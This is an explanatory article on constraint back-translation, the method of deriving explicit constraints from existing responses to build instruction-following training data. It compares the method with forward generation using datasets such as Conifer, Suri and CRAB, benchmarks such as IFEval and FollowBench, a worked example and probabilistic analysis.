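# Constraint back-translation: deriving explicit constraints from existing responses

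## Two ways to make training examples with explicit constraints

Constraints are explicit requirements on a response beyond its task, such as a word limit, a format, a keyword or a tone. Large language models learn to obey them better from training examples in which the prompt states some constraints and the response satisfies them. Developers usually make these examples by forward generation, writing the constraints first and then having a model write a response to fit. Constraint back-translation instead starts with an existing response. A model or script finds constraints that the response already meets and adds them to the prompt.

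*Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the name "constraint back-translation" and of a notation that suits both methods. A training example has a task x, a set of constraints c and a response y, which should carry out the task and satisfy the constraints. The paper's example of a task is "Write a blog on French cuisine". Suppose the constraints in c are a length of 300 to 350 words, three headings and a friendly tone. The length and the headings are rule-checked constraints, since a program can verify them. The tone is a judged constraint, which a person or a model has to assess.

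In forward generation, a developer starts with an instruction x, writes a constraint c, and sends both to a teacher model, which writes material for the training data. The teacher returns a blog post y. If the limit is 350 words and the post has 410, the example is wrong, and a model trained on it learns that 410 words is acceptable under a 350-word limit. The developer can check the post and discard it or ask for another.

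Constraint back-translation starts from x and an existing post y, which a person or model wrote without these constraints in mind. A script counts 327 words and three headings in the post and adds "between 300 and 350 words, under three headings" to the prompt. A teacher model reads the post and adds that the tone should be friendly. The finished example may look just like one from forward generation, but its errors come from c misdescribing y rather than from y breaking c.

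Back-translation also gives the developer less control. With forward generation, the developer can request a blog post in the style of Shakespeare, but with back-translation, the constraints can only describe what is already in the seed response (the existing text). *IFMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for translation under instructions, starts with the constraints because one added later to an existing text may not suit it. For example, a glossary term may clash with its context. A constraint correctly inferred from a response cannot clash with that response, but it may be one that no user would think to state.

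Developers use these examples in three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning makes the given response more probable after its prompt by minimising −log P(y | x, c), so the model learns to imitate y, including its faults. Preference training takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common algorithm for this. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a script or a judging model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The original y may then be needed only to supply the constraints.

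### Conifer, a case of forward generation

In *Conifer*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) built one of the datasets that Qi and colleagues compare with their own. They started with 6,000 user queries from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and used GPT-4 Turbo for nearly all the remaining steps. The model rewrote each query in at least three forms, keeping the core entities. For each form, it listed possible constraints, sorted into categories and items. A request for names, for example, might have the category "Cultural Background" with "Chinese" as an item. The model then added some of these constraints to the instruction, producing up to five versions of increasing difficulty, each with more constraints than the last.

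GPT-4 tended to add constraints on content and had trouble adding numerical and format constraints. Sun and colleagues therefore took 1,000 of the instructions and had GPT-4 add format or numerical constraints to them, using a list of 32 that the researchers had reviewed by hand. The pipeline produced 35,613 instructions, and GPT-4 wrote a response to each.

Two filters checked the instructions, but not whether GPT-4's responses complied with them. One removed rewritten queries that lacked the context for a sensible answer, and the other dealt with constraints that contradicted each other. The closest thing to a check on the responses covers 2,327 of the hardest instructions. For these, GPT-4 named the constraints that a response had missed and then wrote a new response, and the whole exchange went into the training data. Whether the remaining examples are correct depends on how well GPT-4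 followed its own instructions.

Other forward pipelines do check the responses. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes using only constraints that rules can check, with a validation script for each type that discards failing responses. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) also reports excluding responses that miss their constraints. Filtering ensures that the remaining examples satisfy their constraints, but it wastes the responses that fail, and more of them fail where the teacher is weakest. Constraints that need a model's judgment are harder to filter on, because that model can be wrong.

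### How often did the teachers comply?

Two benchmarks from 2023 supplied most of the numbers in this debate, and later work on constraint back-translation still reports its results on them.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a Google benchmark that uses only constraints that are checked by rules. Each of its 541 prompts has one or more constraints, drawn from 25 types that include word counts, required and forbidden keywords, numbers of bullet points, JSON output and a ban on commas.

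IFEval yields four scores. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that a model satisfies (IFEval calls each constraint an "instruction"). Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model satisfies every constraint. Each has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring tests only the original response. Loose scoring also tests altered copies, with the asterisks of bold text stripped out or the first or last line removed, and counts a constraint as satisfied if any copy passes. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass a response that breaks its word limit by one line, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Many papers report only the average of the four scores, which *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes as the standard protocol.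 This average is usually higher than strict prompt-level accuracy. In November 2023, under strict scoring, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of the constraints, but it satisfied all the constraints on only 76.9% of the prompts.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also covers judged constraints. Its 820 instructions have constraints on content, situation, style, format or the pattern of given examples, plus a mixed category. Level 1 adds one constraint to a plain request, and each later level adds another, up to five. For example, "Why can I see the moon during the day?" becomes a request for a table with two named columns, then for a table whose explanations stay within 20 words. Rules score the closed-ended tasks. GPT-4 judges the open-ended ones, using the whole sequence of levels to identify each constraint. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human experts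 88% of the time.

The two main scores are rates over m instructions with n constraints each. Let s(i,j) be 1 if the response to instruction i satisfies constraint j, and 0 otherwise.

- Hard satisfaction rate = (1/m) Σᵢ [s(i,1) × s(i,2) × … × s(i,n)]
- Soft satisfaction rate = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i,j)

The hard rate measures how often a model meets all the constraints together, since a single miss makes the product zero. The soft rate gives partial credit. The two can differ widely. A model that met each of five constraints 90% of the time, independently, would have a soft rate of 90% but a hard rate of only 59%. FollowBench also reports how many consecutive levels a model passes, starting from level 1.

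GPT-4's hard rate fell from 84.7% at level 1 to 61.9% at level 5, where its soft rate was 72.3%. On average, it passed 3.3 consecutive levels. If its misses at level 5 had been independent, a soft rate of 72.3% would have meant full compliance only about 20% of the time, so the misses must have clustered in the same responses. This clustering helps forward generation slightly because it leaves more responses wholly correct, but nearly four in ten still missed at least one constraint. The results don't carry over directly to Conifer, because its prompts are different and GPT-4 graded many of its own answers in this test. They are still relevant because the version tested was an early GPT-4 Turbo, from the same line of models that wrote Conifer's responses.

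*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) similarly found that leading models of the time failed to keep to stated length limits.

Qi and colleagues argued for back-translation in 2024 on the grounds that even the best models could not follow complex instructions well, so forward generation produced flawed data or required laborious filtering. Back-translation is easier for the teacher model, which only has to identify constraints that a response already meets.

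The benchmark scores support the first half of that argument, at least for the models of 2023 and 2024. The second half, that spotting a property is easier than producing it, is plausible but less certain. It clearly holds for scripts, since one line of code can count the words in a finished post. For a language model, it depends on the constraint. Qi and colleagues used Python scripts for length and five other types of constraint, partly because they expected constraints generated by a model to be noisy.

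They also kept the original response because writing under constraints might make the text worse. They had Llama3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answer 100 instructions drawn from IFEval and FollowBench, once with the constraints and once without. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the constrained responses full marks for engagingness, understandability, fluency and coherence less often. Some of that difference may simply come from following the constraints, since a judge looking for engaging prose gives no credit for a response being short at the user's request.

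### Where the idea came from

Back-translation began in machine translation, where a system learns from pairs of sentences in two languages. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had 4.2 million English–German pairs and 160 million German sentences with no English translation. They machine-translated 3.6 million of those German sentences into English and trained an English-to-German system on both the new pairs and the real ones. The synthetic English was sometimes wrong, but the German, which the system was learning to write, was real text. The method added 2.8 to 3.7 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, across the two directions between English and German. Constraint back-translation likewise uses a machine to fill in the input and leaves the output unchanged, though that output, the seed response,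 may itself come from a model.

In an early use of constraints in machine translation, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) ran a pilot study on letting users set how polite a translation should be (*Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*).

By April 2023, a year and a half before constraint back-translation got its name, *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had described InstructCTG, a system trained on constraints derived from natural text. It used taggers, parsers, classifiers and simple rules to find constraints that ordinary sentences already satisfied. From "He bought a car", for example, it could derive the keywords "buy" and "car" and a sequence of parts of speech. Templates then turned the constraints into instructions such as "Write something with positive sentiment". This produced a million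 training pairs for each of five categories (keywords, syntax, meaning, style and length) and another million that combined constraints. Most of these examples had no real task beyond "write something", so in the notation above they pair c with y and leave x nearly empty. For paraphrasing and question generation, however, InstructCTG added derived constraints to an existing task, which is constraint back-translation.

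*COLLIE* is a more partial precedent. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose 13 constraint structures, such as a sentence with a set number of words and given words at given positions, and took the values from Wikipedia, news articles and books. Because the values came from real text, each constraint had at least one natural solution. But they built a test, not a training set. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tried, satisfied 50.9% of the constraints on average.

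Meanwhile, others were inferring the whole prompt, including the task, which is called instruction back-translation. In *LongForm*, Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-3 each of 15,000 human-written passages and asked what instruction it could be the answer to. They also added a length request to 30% of the prompts, sometimes with an exact number of words or sentences taken from the text, which is constraint back-translation on a small scale. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took the name from Sennrich's method. They used 3,200 human-annotated pairs to train a backward model, p(x | y), which predicts a prompt from a text, and ran it on 502,000 web passages. A second model then rated the pairs, and only the best were used for training.

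Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) made constraints central in *Suri*, back-translating prompts with about ten constraints each from 20,000 long human-written texts. Then, in October 2024, Qi and colleagues kept both the task and the response from existing instruction data and inferred only the constraints. They argued that this is easier for the teacher model than inventing the task and constraints together. InstructCTG had already derived constraints, but Qi and colleagues did so on general chatbot data, using a language model to propose constraints far more varied than a fixed set of classifiers could detect.

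*VerIF* (2025) later used this procedure to build 22,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applied it to machine translation, the field where back-translation started, by extracting constraints from existing reference translations.

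## How constraints are read off an existing response

Suri and CRAB, the dataset Qi and colleagues built, both keep the seed response as the text a model learns to write. Suri's human-written texts had no prompts, while CRAB's seed responses already came with prompts.

### Suri: long human texts

Suri's 20,000 texts come in roughly equal parts from fan fiction, books and web pages. Pham and colleagues merged the chapters of the fan fiction and removed tables of contents and acknowledgements from the books. They filtered the web pages for language, repetition and offensive words, among other things, and reduced the amount of news and religious writing. About 300,000 pages passed, and they used 6,646 of them. Every text has between 2,048 and 5,024 words. The researchers cut longer texts to fit, so some stories stop before their ending.

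They then told GPT-4-turbo to assume that the author of a text had followed detailed instructions, and to work out what those instructions might have been. The model returned a main goal and a bulleted list of about ten constraints, in the order the text meets them. Some concern style ("use short, choppy sentences for emphasis"), some content ("mention an impressionist painting with a leopard"), and others both. The model had to include specific elements of the text but avoid direct quotations, which limits how much of the text ends up in the instructions. This step cost about $2,000, or ten cents a text.

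Constraints can also be broad or specific. A first-person perspective throughout a story is broad, while a cliffhanger at the end of its first chapter is specific. Pham and colleagues used a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to classify the constraints, and it labelled 56% of them broad. It also labelled more than half of the constraints in a typical prompt as purely about content, although the researchers had asked for a fair balance. Content constraints listed in story order are close to a plot outline, so a Suri prompt determines much of what the response says as well as how it says it.

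GPT-4-turbo next edited each constraint to make it false, changing as little as possible and keeping the main goal. In the paper's example, a first-person perspective becomes third-person, and a request for cliffhangers becomes a request for none. Each text therefore has two prompts of similar length (411 and 386 tokens on average), one with the true constraints and one with the false ones. The false prompts serve as negative examples in training.

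Preference training normally needs better and worse responses, but Pham and colleagues considered it too hard and too expensive to pay people to compare texts of several thousand words. Editing the prompt instead avoids this comparison. The edits have to be small because otherwise a model could tell the prompts apart by their subject, without learning anything about the constraint. The method also depends on the original constraint being true. If GPT-4-turbo wrongly describes a third-person story as first-person, the edited "false" version will be correct, and the model will be trained to do the opposite of what it should.

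### CRAB: prompts and responses from chatbot data

Qi and colleagues drew on four public datasets (Alpaca GPT4, Orca Chat, Evol Instruct and OpenAssistant). They took only the top-rated examples from the two datasets that had quality ratings. They also required responses of more than 300 words, expecting longer ones to satisfy a wider variety of constraints. They then sampled 4,500 prompt–response pairs from what remained.

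The researchers read 200 ShareGPT conversations and listed 13 types of constraint that users commonly set. They gave these types to Llama3-70B-Instruct as examples, along with each prompt and response, and asked for constraints that the response already satisfied. The model proposed constraints of more than 100 types. It then checked each one against the response, and the researchers discarded any that the response didn't satisfy. They used Python scripts for another six types.

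The following table lists all 19 types, with the share of CRAB's examples for which the pipeline generated a constraint of each type.

| Type | What it specifies | Found by | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Circumstances in which the task applies | Model | 36.9% |
| Writing style | Tone or style for the audience | Model | 81.3% |
| Semantic elements | Main theme or focus | Model | 99.5% |
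| Morphological | Words or formatting to avoid | Model | 99.7% |
| Multi-lingual | Language of the response | Model | 94.8% |
| Literary devices | Devices to use | Model | 91.7% |
| Grammatical structure | Kinds of sentence to use | Model | 99.1% |
| Hierarchical instructions | Which parts take priority | Model | 83.1% |
| Output format | Table, JSON, code and so on | Model | 15.2% |
| Paragraphs | Number of paragraphs and their separators | Model | 71.3% |
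| Specific sentence | A phrase at the beginning or end | Model | 70.1% |
| Header format | Bold, italics or capitals for titles and keywords | Model | 9.5% |
| Item listing | Bullets, numbers or hyphens | Model | 67.7% |
| Length | Words in the response | Script | 47.6% |
| Words per sentence | Sentence length | Script | 15.1% |
| Sentences per paragraph | Paragraph length | Script | 20.6% |
| Characters per word | Word length | Script | 21.4% |
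| Keywords | Terms to include | Script | 45.1% |
| Punctuation | Marks to avoid | Script | 21.6% |

The shares add up to about 11 constraint types per example, nine of which came from the model. A script could measure the length of every response, so the figures for scripts are presumably lower because Qi and colleagues chose to use them only some of the time. They used scripts to reduce noise, but most of the constraints in CRAB were still generated by Llama from the text.

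Some of the highest shares look suspicious. It is hard to believe that nine in ten chatbot answers contain a literary device worth asking for. In one of the researchers' examples, the "literary device" is a step-by-step breakdown. A model given a list of constraint types to fill tends to find something for each.

The researchers later used a similar prompt for *VerIF*, and its wording shows one way to limit this. The prompt lists ten constraint types and asks the model for one sentence of 10 to 20 words on each, in varied phrasing, or "NULL" if the response offers no basis for that type.

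The scripts fill in templates. One of CRAB's length templates has blanks for a lower and an upper word limit. A script counts the words in the response using NLTK, a standard Python library for processing text, and then picks a random range that includes the count. For keywords, an extraction program called YAKE picks the three most significant terms in the response. The punctuation constraint bans a mark, so the script has to find one that the response does not contain. The researchers wrote several paraphrases of each template to vary the wording of the request.

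To remove near-duplicates, they used ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording two texts share. In its usual balanced form, it is

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n),

where m and n are the lengths of the two texts in words and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. CRAB's threshold is 0.6.

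Finally, Qi and colleagues sampled six to eight of the remaining constraints for each example, shuffled them and added them to the prompt. They weighted the sampling because some types of constraint apply to far fewer responses than others. For situation constraints, they instead had the model write a more detailed version of the whole prompt to replace the original, because situation constraints written separately tended to repeat the original prompt.

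For variety, a quarter of the examples have fewer than six or more than eight constraints, with a maximum of 14. Half of the examples include one to three demonstrations, which are complete examples placed before the request. The dataset has 13,500 examples with an average of 7.1 constraints. With 4,500 seed pairs, that would be three examples per pair, perhaps with a different selection of constraints each time. However, the paper's introduction gives the number of seed pairs as 13,500.

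### A worked example

Suppose the original prompt is "Explain how to look after a cast-iron pan" and the seed response is as follows. (It is far too short for CRAB, but easier to check by hand.)

> Wash your cast-iron pan while it is still warm. Use hot water and a stiff brush, and skip the long soak, which causes rust.
>
> Dry the pan at once. Then rub a thin coat of oil over the cooking surface and heat the pan for ten minutes.
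>
> Don't worry if food sticks at first. The pan gets better every time you cook with it.

The scripts run first. Splitting the text at spaces gives 64 words across three paragraphs (24 + 23 + 17), each with two sentences. The longest sentence has 18 words. For the length constraint, a script draws a lower limit below 64 and an upper limit above it, such as 50 and 90.

Even a word count depends on what the program counts as a word. Some programs count punctuation marks as separate items and split "Don't" in two. This text has six full stops and two commas, so such a program would report 73. Both counts fall between 50 and 90, but if the script had drawn an upper limit of 70, the response would pass under only one of them. The program that derives the constraint should therefore count words the same way as any program that later checks it.

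Suppose the keyword extractor returns "cast-iron pan", "oil" and "rust". The prompt already contains "cast-iron pan", so requiring it would add nothing, but "oil" and "rust" can be kept as required keywords. The response contains no exclamation marks, so another constraint can ban them.

A teacher model then reads the prompt and response and proposes five judged constraints:

- Use a friendly, reassuring tone.
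- Use a friendly, encouraging tone.
- Give the steps in the order in which to do them.
- Explain the reason for every step.
- Write in English.

The recheck should reject the fourth constraint because the response explains why not to soak the pan but gives no reason for the oil or the heating. This is a typical model error, since the constraint is partly true and sounds like a feature of a good answer.

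The first two constraints have five words each and share four of them in the same order, so their ROUGE-L score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8. This is above 0.6, so the filter removes one of them. But the filter compares only wording. "Sound warm and supportive" would score 0 against either constraint, so the filter would keep it even though it means much the same thing. "Write the answer in English" and "Write the answer in verse" also score 0.8, so the filter would remove one of them even though the two requirements are unrelated.

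Writing in English is true of the response, but almost any response to an English prompt would be in English, so the developer might drop that too. That leaves length, paragraphs, keywords, punctuation, tone and order, which makes six constraints. The finished prompt could read:

> Explain how to look after a cast-iron pan. Write more than 50 but fewer than 90 words, in three paragraphs. Mention oil and rust, and don't use exclamation marks. Keep the tone friendly and reassuring, and give the steps in order.

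The training example consists of this prompt and the original response, with not a word of the response changed.

### Script or model?

Scripts are the obvious choice for anything a program can count, and a pilot experiment in *VerIF* supports this. The task was to pick which of two responses better followed an instruction. When the worse response broke a length, format or keyword constraint, automatically generated code picked correctly 60.6% of the time, against 31.5% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. When it broke a style or content constraint, the model picked correctly 48.1% of the time and the code 13.2%. (Scores this far below 50% suggest that a tie counted as a failure.) The experiment tested checking constraints rather than proposing them, but both require determining whether a text has a given property.

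Scripts can still go badly wrong, as CRAB's printed example shows. The prompt is a request for an easy "J Perm", a sequence of moves for solving a Rubik's Cube, and the response explains one in ordinary English. One constraint that the scripts derived requires every word to have at least 15 characters, which hardly any English text could meet. Another requires at least 160 words, but the response has only about 156 when split at spaces. The cause may be a program that counts punctuation, as in the pan example. Either figure is well below the 300-word minimum that the researchers describe. The keyword script produced "complicated finger tricks", "Perm PLL" and "Perm PLL algorithm". All three appear in the response, but "Perm PLL" is a fragment of "Perm PLL algorithm" that no user would request.

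A faulty template makes the same mistake every time it runs, so errors like these can spread. But they are easy to find and fix, since anyone who reads a few examples will notice the 15-character rule, and correcting one line of code fixes every case.

The model's errors in this example are subtler. The response describes its sequence as having 10 moves but lists 13. Llama3-70B-Instruct relied on the stated number instead of counting the moves, and rewrote the prompt to ask for a sequence of 10 moves or fewer. The same model could easily repeat the mistake when rechecking its work.

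Choosing better seed responses would help here. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) uses back-translation to build a test, and derives constraints only from responses that solved their task. This filter is easy to apply where answers are clearly right or wrong, but harder to apply to a blog post on French cuisine. The paper also fits the types of constraint to the task, including one for the method of reasoning.

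### Exact value or range?

A script can count the words in a response exactly, so the constraint could specify 64 words. Exact values work well for small numbers. The prompt in *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* includes the sample constraint "Answer with exactly three sentences", which a person might request and a writer can plan for.

For word counts, a range is closer to what people ask for than an exact number, and it leaves room for differences in counting. Few users need exactly 64 words, and models still often struggle with requests such as a 500-word composition, according to *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026).

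The range then needs a sensible width and position. "Between 10 and 2,000 words" is true of the pan response, but also of nearly any other. A range always centred on the true count would teach the model to aim for the midpoint, and drawing the limits at random avoids this. A one-sided limit can also be too loose. "Fewer than 1,000 words" is true of the pan response, but a user who sets that limit probably expects more than 64.

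### List or flowing prose?

Suri's bulleted lists follow the order of the text, which suits constraints on a story, where the order of events matters. CRAB's constraints mostly apply to the whole response, so shuffling them loses little information and keeps the model from relying on a fixed order.

A list keeps each constraint separate, so a program can check it, drop it or, as in Suri, replace it with a false version. Prose like the pan prompt may look more like a real message, but someone has to write it. A model that rewrites the list as prose may lose a constraint or change its meaning ("more than 50 but fewer than 90 words" could become "about 90 words"), so the result needs another check. The developer can catch some errors by storing the list alongside the prose and comparing the two.

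### How many constraints, and which?

Back-translation makes it easy to add many constraints. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) notes that when ready-made constraints are added to a prompt, checking them for consistency gets harder as the prompt grows more complicated. Constraints read correctly off a single response can't contradict each other, because that response satisfies them all. Qi and colleagues chose six to eight constraints because earlier research had found that models did better after training on more of them. The benchmarks they used have fewer, with one to three per prompt in IFEval and at most five in FollowBench. *VerIF* discards prompts with fewer than two constraints and averages 6.2.

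There are two reasons to limit the number of constraints in a prompt. First, few users are willing to type out long lists of constraints, as *UNSPECIFIC* also points out, so a prompt with 14 of them resembles few of the prompts a model receives in use. Second, each added constraint makes it more likely that the prompt contains an error. If each constraint is correct 98% of the time, independently of the others, a prompt with two constraints is entirely correct 96% of the time, but a prompt with seven only 87% of the time.

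Varying the number of constraints is a reasonable compromise, and both datasets do this to some extent. A quarter of CRAB's examples fall outside the usual range. Pham and colleagues varied how many of Suri's constraints they put in each prompt for supervised fine-tuning, but used one per prompt when training on the false versions.

The choice of which constraints to keep also matters. CRAB's 94.8% share for language constraints suggests that one of the few constraints in many of its prompts could be something like "write in English". *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark built from constraints in real conversations, tests for such trivially satisfied constraints by sampling a model's responses to 100 tasks without stating the constraint and checking how often they satisfy it anyway. It excludes constraints that responses are likely to meet unprompted, as well as requests such as "Write a creative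 response", on which judges may disagree.

A developer could adapt this to back-translation by generating several new responses to the original prompt and keeping the constraints that most of them fail. For the pan prompt, this test would probably keep the 90-word limit, since chatbots tend to give longer answers to such questions, and drop the rule about giving the steps in order. Generating extra responses for every prompt offsets part of the saving from reusing an existing one.

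## What the method can teach in principle

The choice of constraints affects both what a model learns from a response and how natural the prompt looks. Let p(y | x) be the share of seed responses to the prompt x that are y. Let q(c | x, y) be the probability that the pipeline, given x and y, adds the constraints c. The pipeline describes the response, and q covers all its parts: the scripts, the teacher model, any recheck and the final random sampling.

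1. To produce an example with constraints c and response y, the seed response has to be y and the describer has to choose c. The probability of both is p(y | x) × q(c | x, y).
2. Other responses can lead to the same constraints. Adding up this product over every possible response y′ gives the overall probability of c, which is Σ p(y′ | x) × q(c | x, y′).
3. Dividing the product by the sum gives the share of examples with this prompt and these constraints whose response is y:

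   p(y | x, c) = p(y | x) × q(c | x, y) / Σ p(y′ | x) × q(c | x, y′)

4. Fine-tuning minimises the average of −log P(y | x, c). For any one prompt, that average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the data, so training aims at this formula.

The sum is the same for every y, so p(y | x, c) is proportional to p(y | x) × q(c | x, y). The ideal model gives higher probability to responses that are common for the task and that the describer tends to label with these constraints.

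Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, derived the same result for an agent that attempts a request and then learns from a description of what it did, a form of hindsight relabelling. They needed the descriptions to resemble real requests. They also warned against learning from the wrong mix of attempts. For example, if most people send a robot to the kitchen, descriptions of trips elsewhere help little. Both points also apply to constraints.

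The formula gives the training target, which a model would reach with plenty of data and the capacity to fit it. Qi and colleagues started from pretrained language models and made three or four passes over a modest dataset, so their models could fall short of the target or generalise beyond it.

### Three possible lengths

Suppose that 20% of the seed responses to a prompt have 60 words, 50% have 150 words and 30% have 400 words. The constraint is "fewer than 200 words". The table shows what a model would learn from three describers:

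- The thorough describer adds the constraint whenever it is true.
- The tight describer always adds it to 150-word responses, but to only one in ten 60-word responses. The others get a limit of 100 words.
- The careless describer works like the thorough one, but also adds the constraint to one in twenty 400-word responses.

| Response | Share of seeds | Learned from thorough describer | Learned from tight describer | Learned from careless describer |
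|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 20% | 29% | 4% | 28% |
| 150 words | 50% | 71% | 96% | 70% |
| 400 words | 30% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

For the tight describer, the products are 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the first is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 4%, of their sum.

The thorough and tight describers make no mistakes, but they teach different behaviour. With the tight one, the model learns to write about 150 words when the limit is 200. That may be closer to what users mean, since someone who wanted 60 words would probably set a limit below 200. With the careless describer, the model learns to exceed the limit 2% of the time.

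Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, illustrate the general problem with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he can open either door 2 or door 3. If he chooses between them at random, door 2 is twice as likely as door 1 to have the car. Someone who considered only the fact that the car isn't behind door 3 would wrongly consider the two doors equally likely. Being told a fact is equivalent to learning that it is true only if the teller is equally likely to report it in every case where it holds. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it rarely applies.

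A script can meet the condition for length. Suppose it draws a lower limit at random from the 40 whole numbers below the word count, and an upper limit from the 40 above it. The constraint "more than 50 but fewer than 90 words" is then equally likely for every count from 51 to 89, so the model learns the natural spread of lengths within that range. A teacher model that picks out whatever seems notable does not guarantee this.

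The model also learns from the constraints that prompts leave out. Suppose 30% of the responses contain a table and the describer always mentions it. Responses to prompts that don't mention a table will then never contain one, and the model will learn to use tables only on request. If the describer mentions only half of the tables, 18% of the responses to the remaining prompts will contain one. Sampling a few constraints from a longer list, as Qi and colleagues did, therefore helps preserve the model's normal behaviour when a user doesn't specify a constraint.

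### How much a constraint narrows the response

Suppose a share s of responses would meet a constraint without being asked to, and the describer states the constraint whenever a response meets it. Conditioning on the constraint then rules out the other responses and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 1/s. The constraint carries log₂(1/s) bits of information, so one that half of responses would meet anyway carries one bit.

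A constraint that 95% of responses meet anyway carries about 0.07 bits of information and makes each remaining response only 1.05 times as likely as before. A constraint that 2% meet carries 5.6 bits and makes each remaining response 50 times as likely. It would take 76 independent constraints of the first kind to narrow the responses as much as one of the second.

The same number is how much a model can reduce its training loss on an example by using the constraint. Ignoring "write in English" barely raises the loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to use the constraint. A prompt with seven such constraints teaches very little, even though it looks demanding. This is a practical concern, since *UNSPECIFIC* found that models could satisfy 20–30% of the constraints derived from a single article without seeing them.

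*SEQUOR* keeps a constraint only if each judge finds it non-trivial in at least 70% of the tasks tested. This sets a minimum of roughly 1.7 bits per constraint, which is the information carried by a constraint that responses meet unprompted 30% of the time.

More informative constraints aren't always better. In an example from *UNSPECIFIC*, a constraint derived from a news article requires an opening about high school students walking out of class across Alaska. Very few articles would start this way by chance, so the constraint carries many bits. But a model can satisfy it by copying the constraint into its answer, and a user who hasn't seen the article is unlikely to ask for such an opening.

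### Rare properties

A constraint that few responses meet carries more information, but back-translation also finds fewer examples of it. The table below shows this for 4,500 seed responses, the same number as in CRAB.

| Share of responses that meet the constraint | Information | Expected number among 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 bits | 4,275 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 2,250 |
| 2% | 5.6 bits | 90 |
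| 0.01% | 13.3 bits | 0.45 |

If one response in 10,000 has a property, there is a 64% chance that the seeds contain no example of it. The developer would need about 30,000 seeds for a 95% chance of at least one example, and a million to expect 100. Reusing each seed with different constraints doesn't help, because the responses stay the same.

A property this rare can be a combination of two ordinary ones. If 1% of responses are tables and 1% are humorous, and the two are independent, one in 10,000 is a humorous table. Unusual styles are even rarer in ordinary chatbot data, and Qi and colleagues suggest that this is why their model did poorly on style constraints.

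Filtering the seeds can also remove common properties. A dataset that strictly followed CRAB's 300-word minimum would contain no response that satisfies the constraint "fewer than 100 words".

These counts do not show that a model can't follow a constraint missing from its training data. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) studies a learner that tries responses and receives an instruction describing each one. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, the learner's worst-case regret (the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best ones) grows at least in proportion to √(KT), where K is the number of possible responses and T the number of rounds. Text has so many possible responses that learning would be impractical under this bound.

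They also proved that the dependence on K disappears if a small number of known features determine how descriptions relate to responses. A pretrained language model presumably has such features. It may already be able to write in Shakespeare's style and need only to learn to follow requests for a style. The calculation therefore shows where back-translation provides no direct training, but experiments are needed to measure how much that matters.

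### Endless things to avoid

Negative constraints have the opposite problem, since far too many are true of a response. If English has 50,000 words in common use and a response uses 150 of them, 49,850 constraints of the form "don't use the word …" are true. Nearly all are useless, because banning a word that one response in 1,000 would use carries only 0.0014 bits of information.

Researchers who build knowledge bases (large collections of facts for computers) face a similar problem. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) notes that there may be infinitely many possible negative statements, but that few are interesting. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) suggests selecting the interesting ones by comparison with similar cases. For example, the fact that the composer Ennio Morricone never lived in the United States is worth recording if many of his peers did.

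The same rule would work for constraints, with newly generated responses to the prompt as the peers. If 98% of them use commas and the seed response doesn't, "no commas" is worth adding and carries 5.6 bits. Without a rule like this, the selection depends on which absences the teacher model happens to generate. That matters for CRAB, because the teacher generated words or formatting to avoid for nearly every example.

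### What forward generation gains and risks

In forward generation, the teacher gives response y with probability t(y | x, c). Fine-tuning trains the model to match t directly, so how often a property occurs in existing text does not matter. The developer can request 500 examples of a rare style, leave out trivially satisfied constraints and choose what the constraints prohibit.

But t includes the teacher's mistakes, so the ideal student makes them just as often unless someone filters them out.

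The constraints can also conflict, and *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) describes precautions for drawing them at random. After choosing a number of paragraphs, the procedure requires a word count of at least ten times that number, so three paragraphs need at least 30 words. A keyword can't be both required and forbidden. The dataset also omits some types of constraint, such as writing entirely in capitals, because they were too hard to combine with others.

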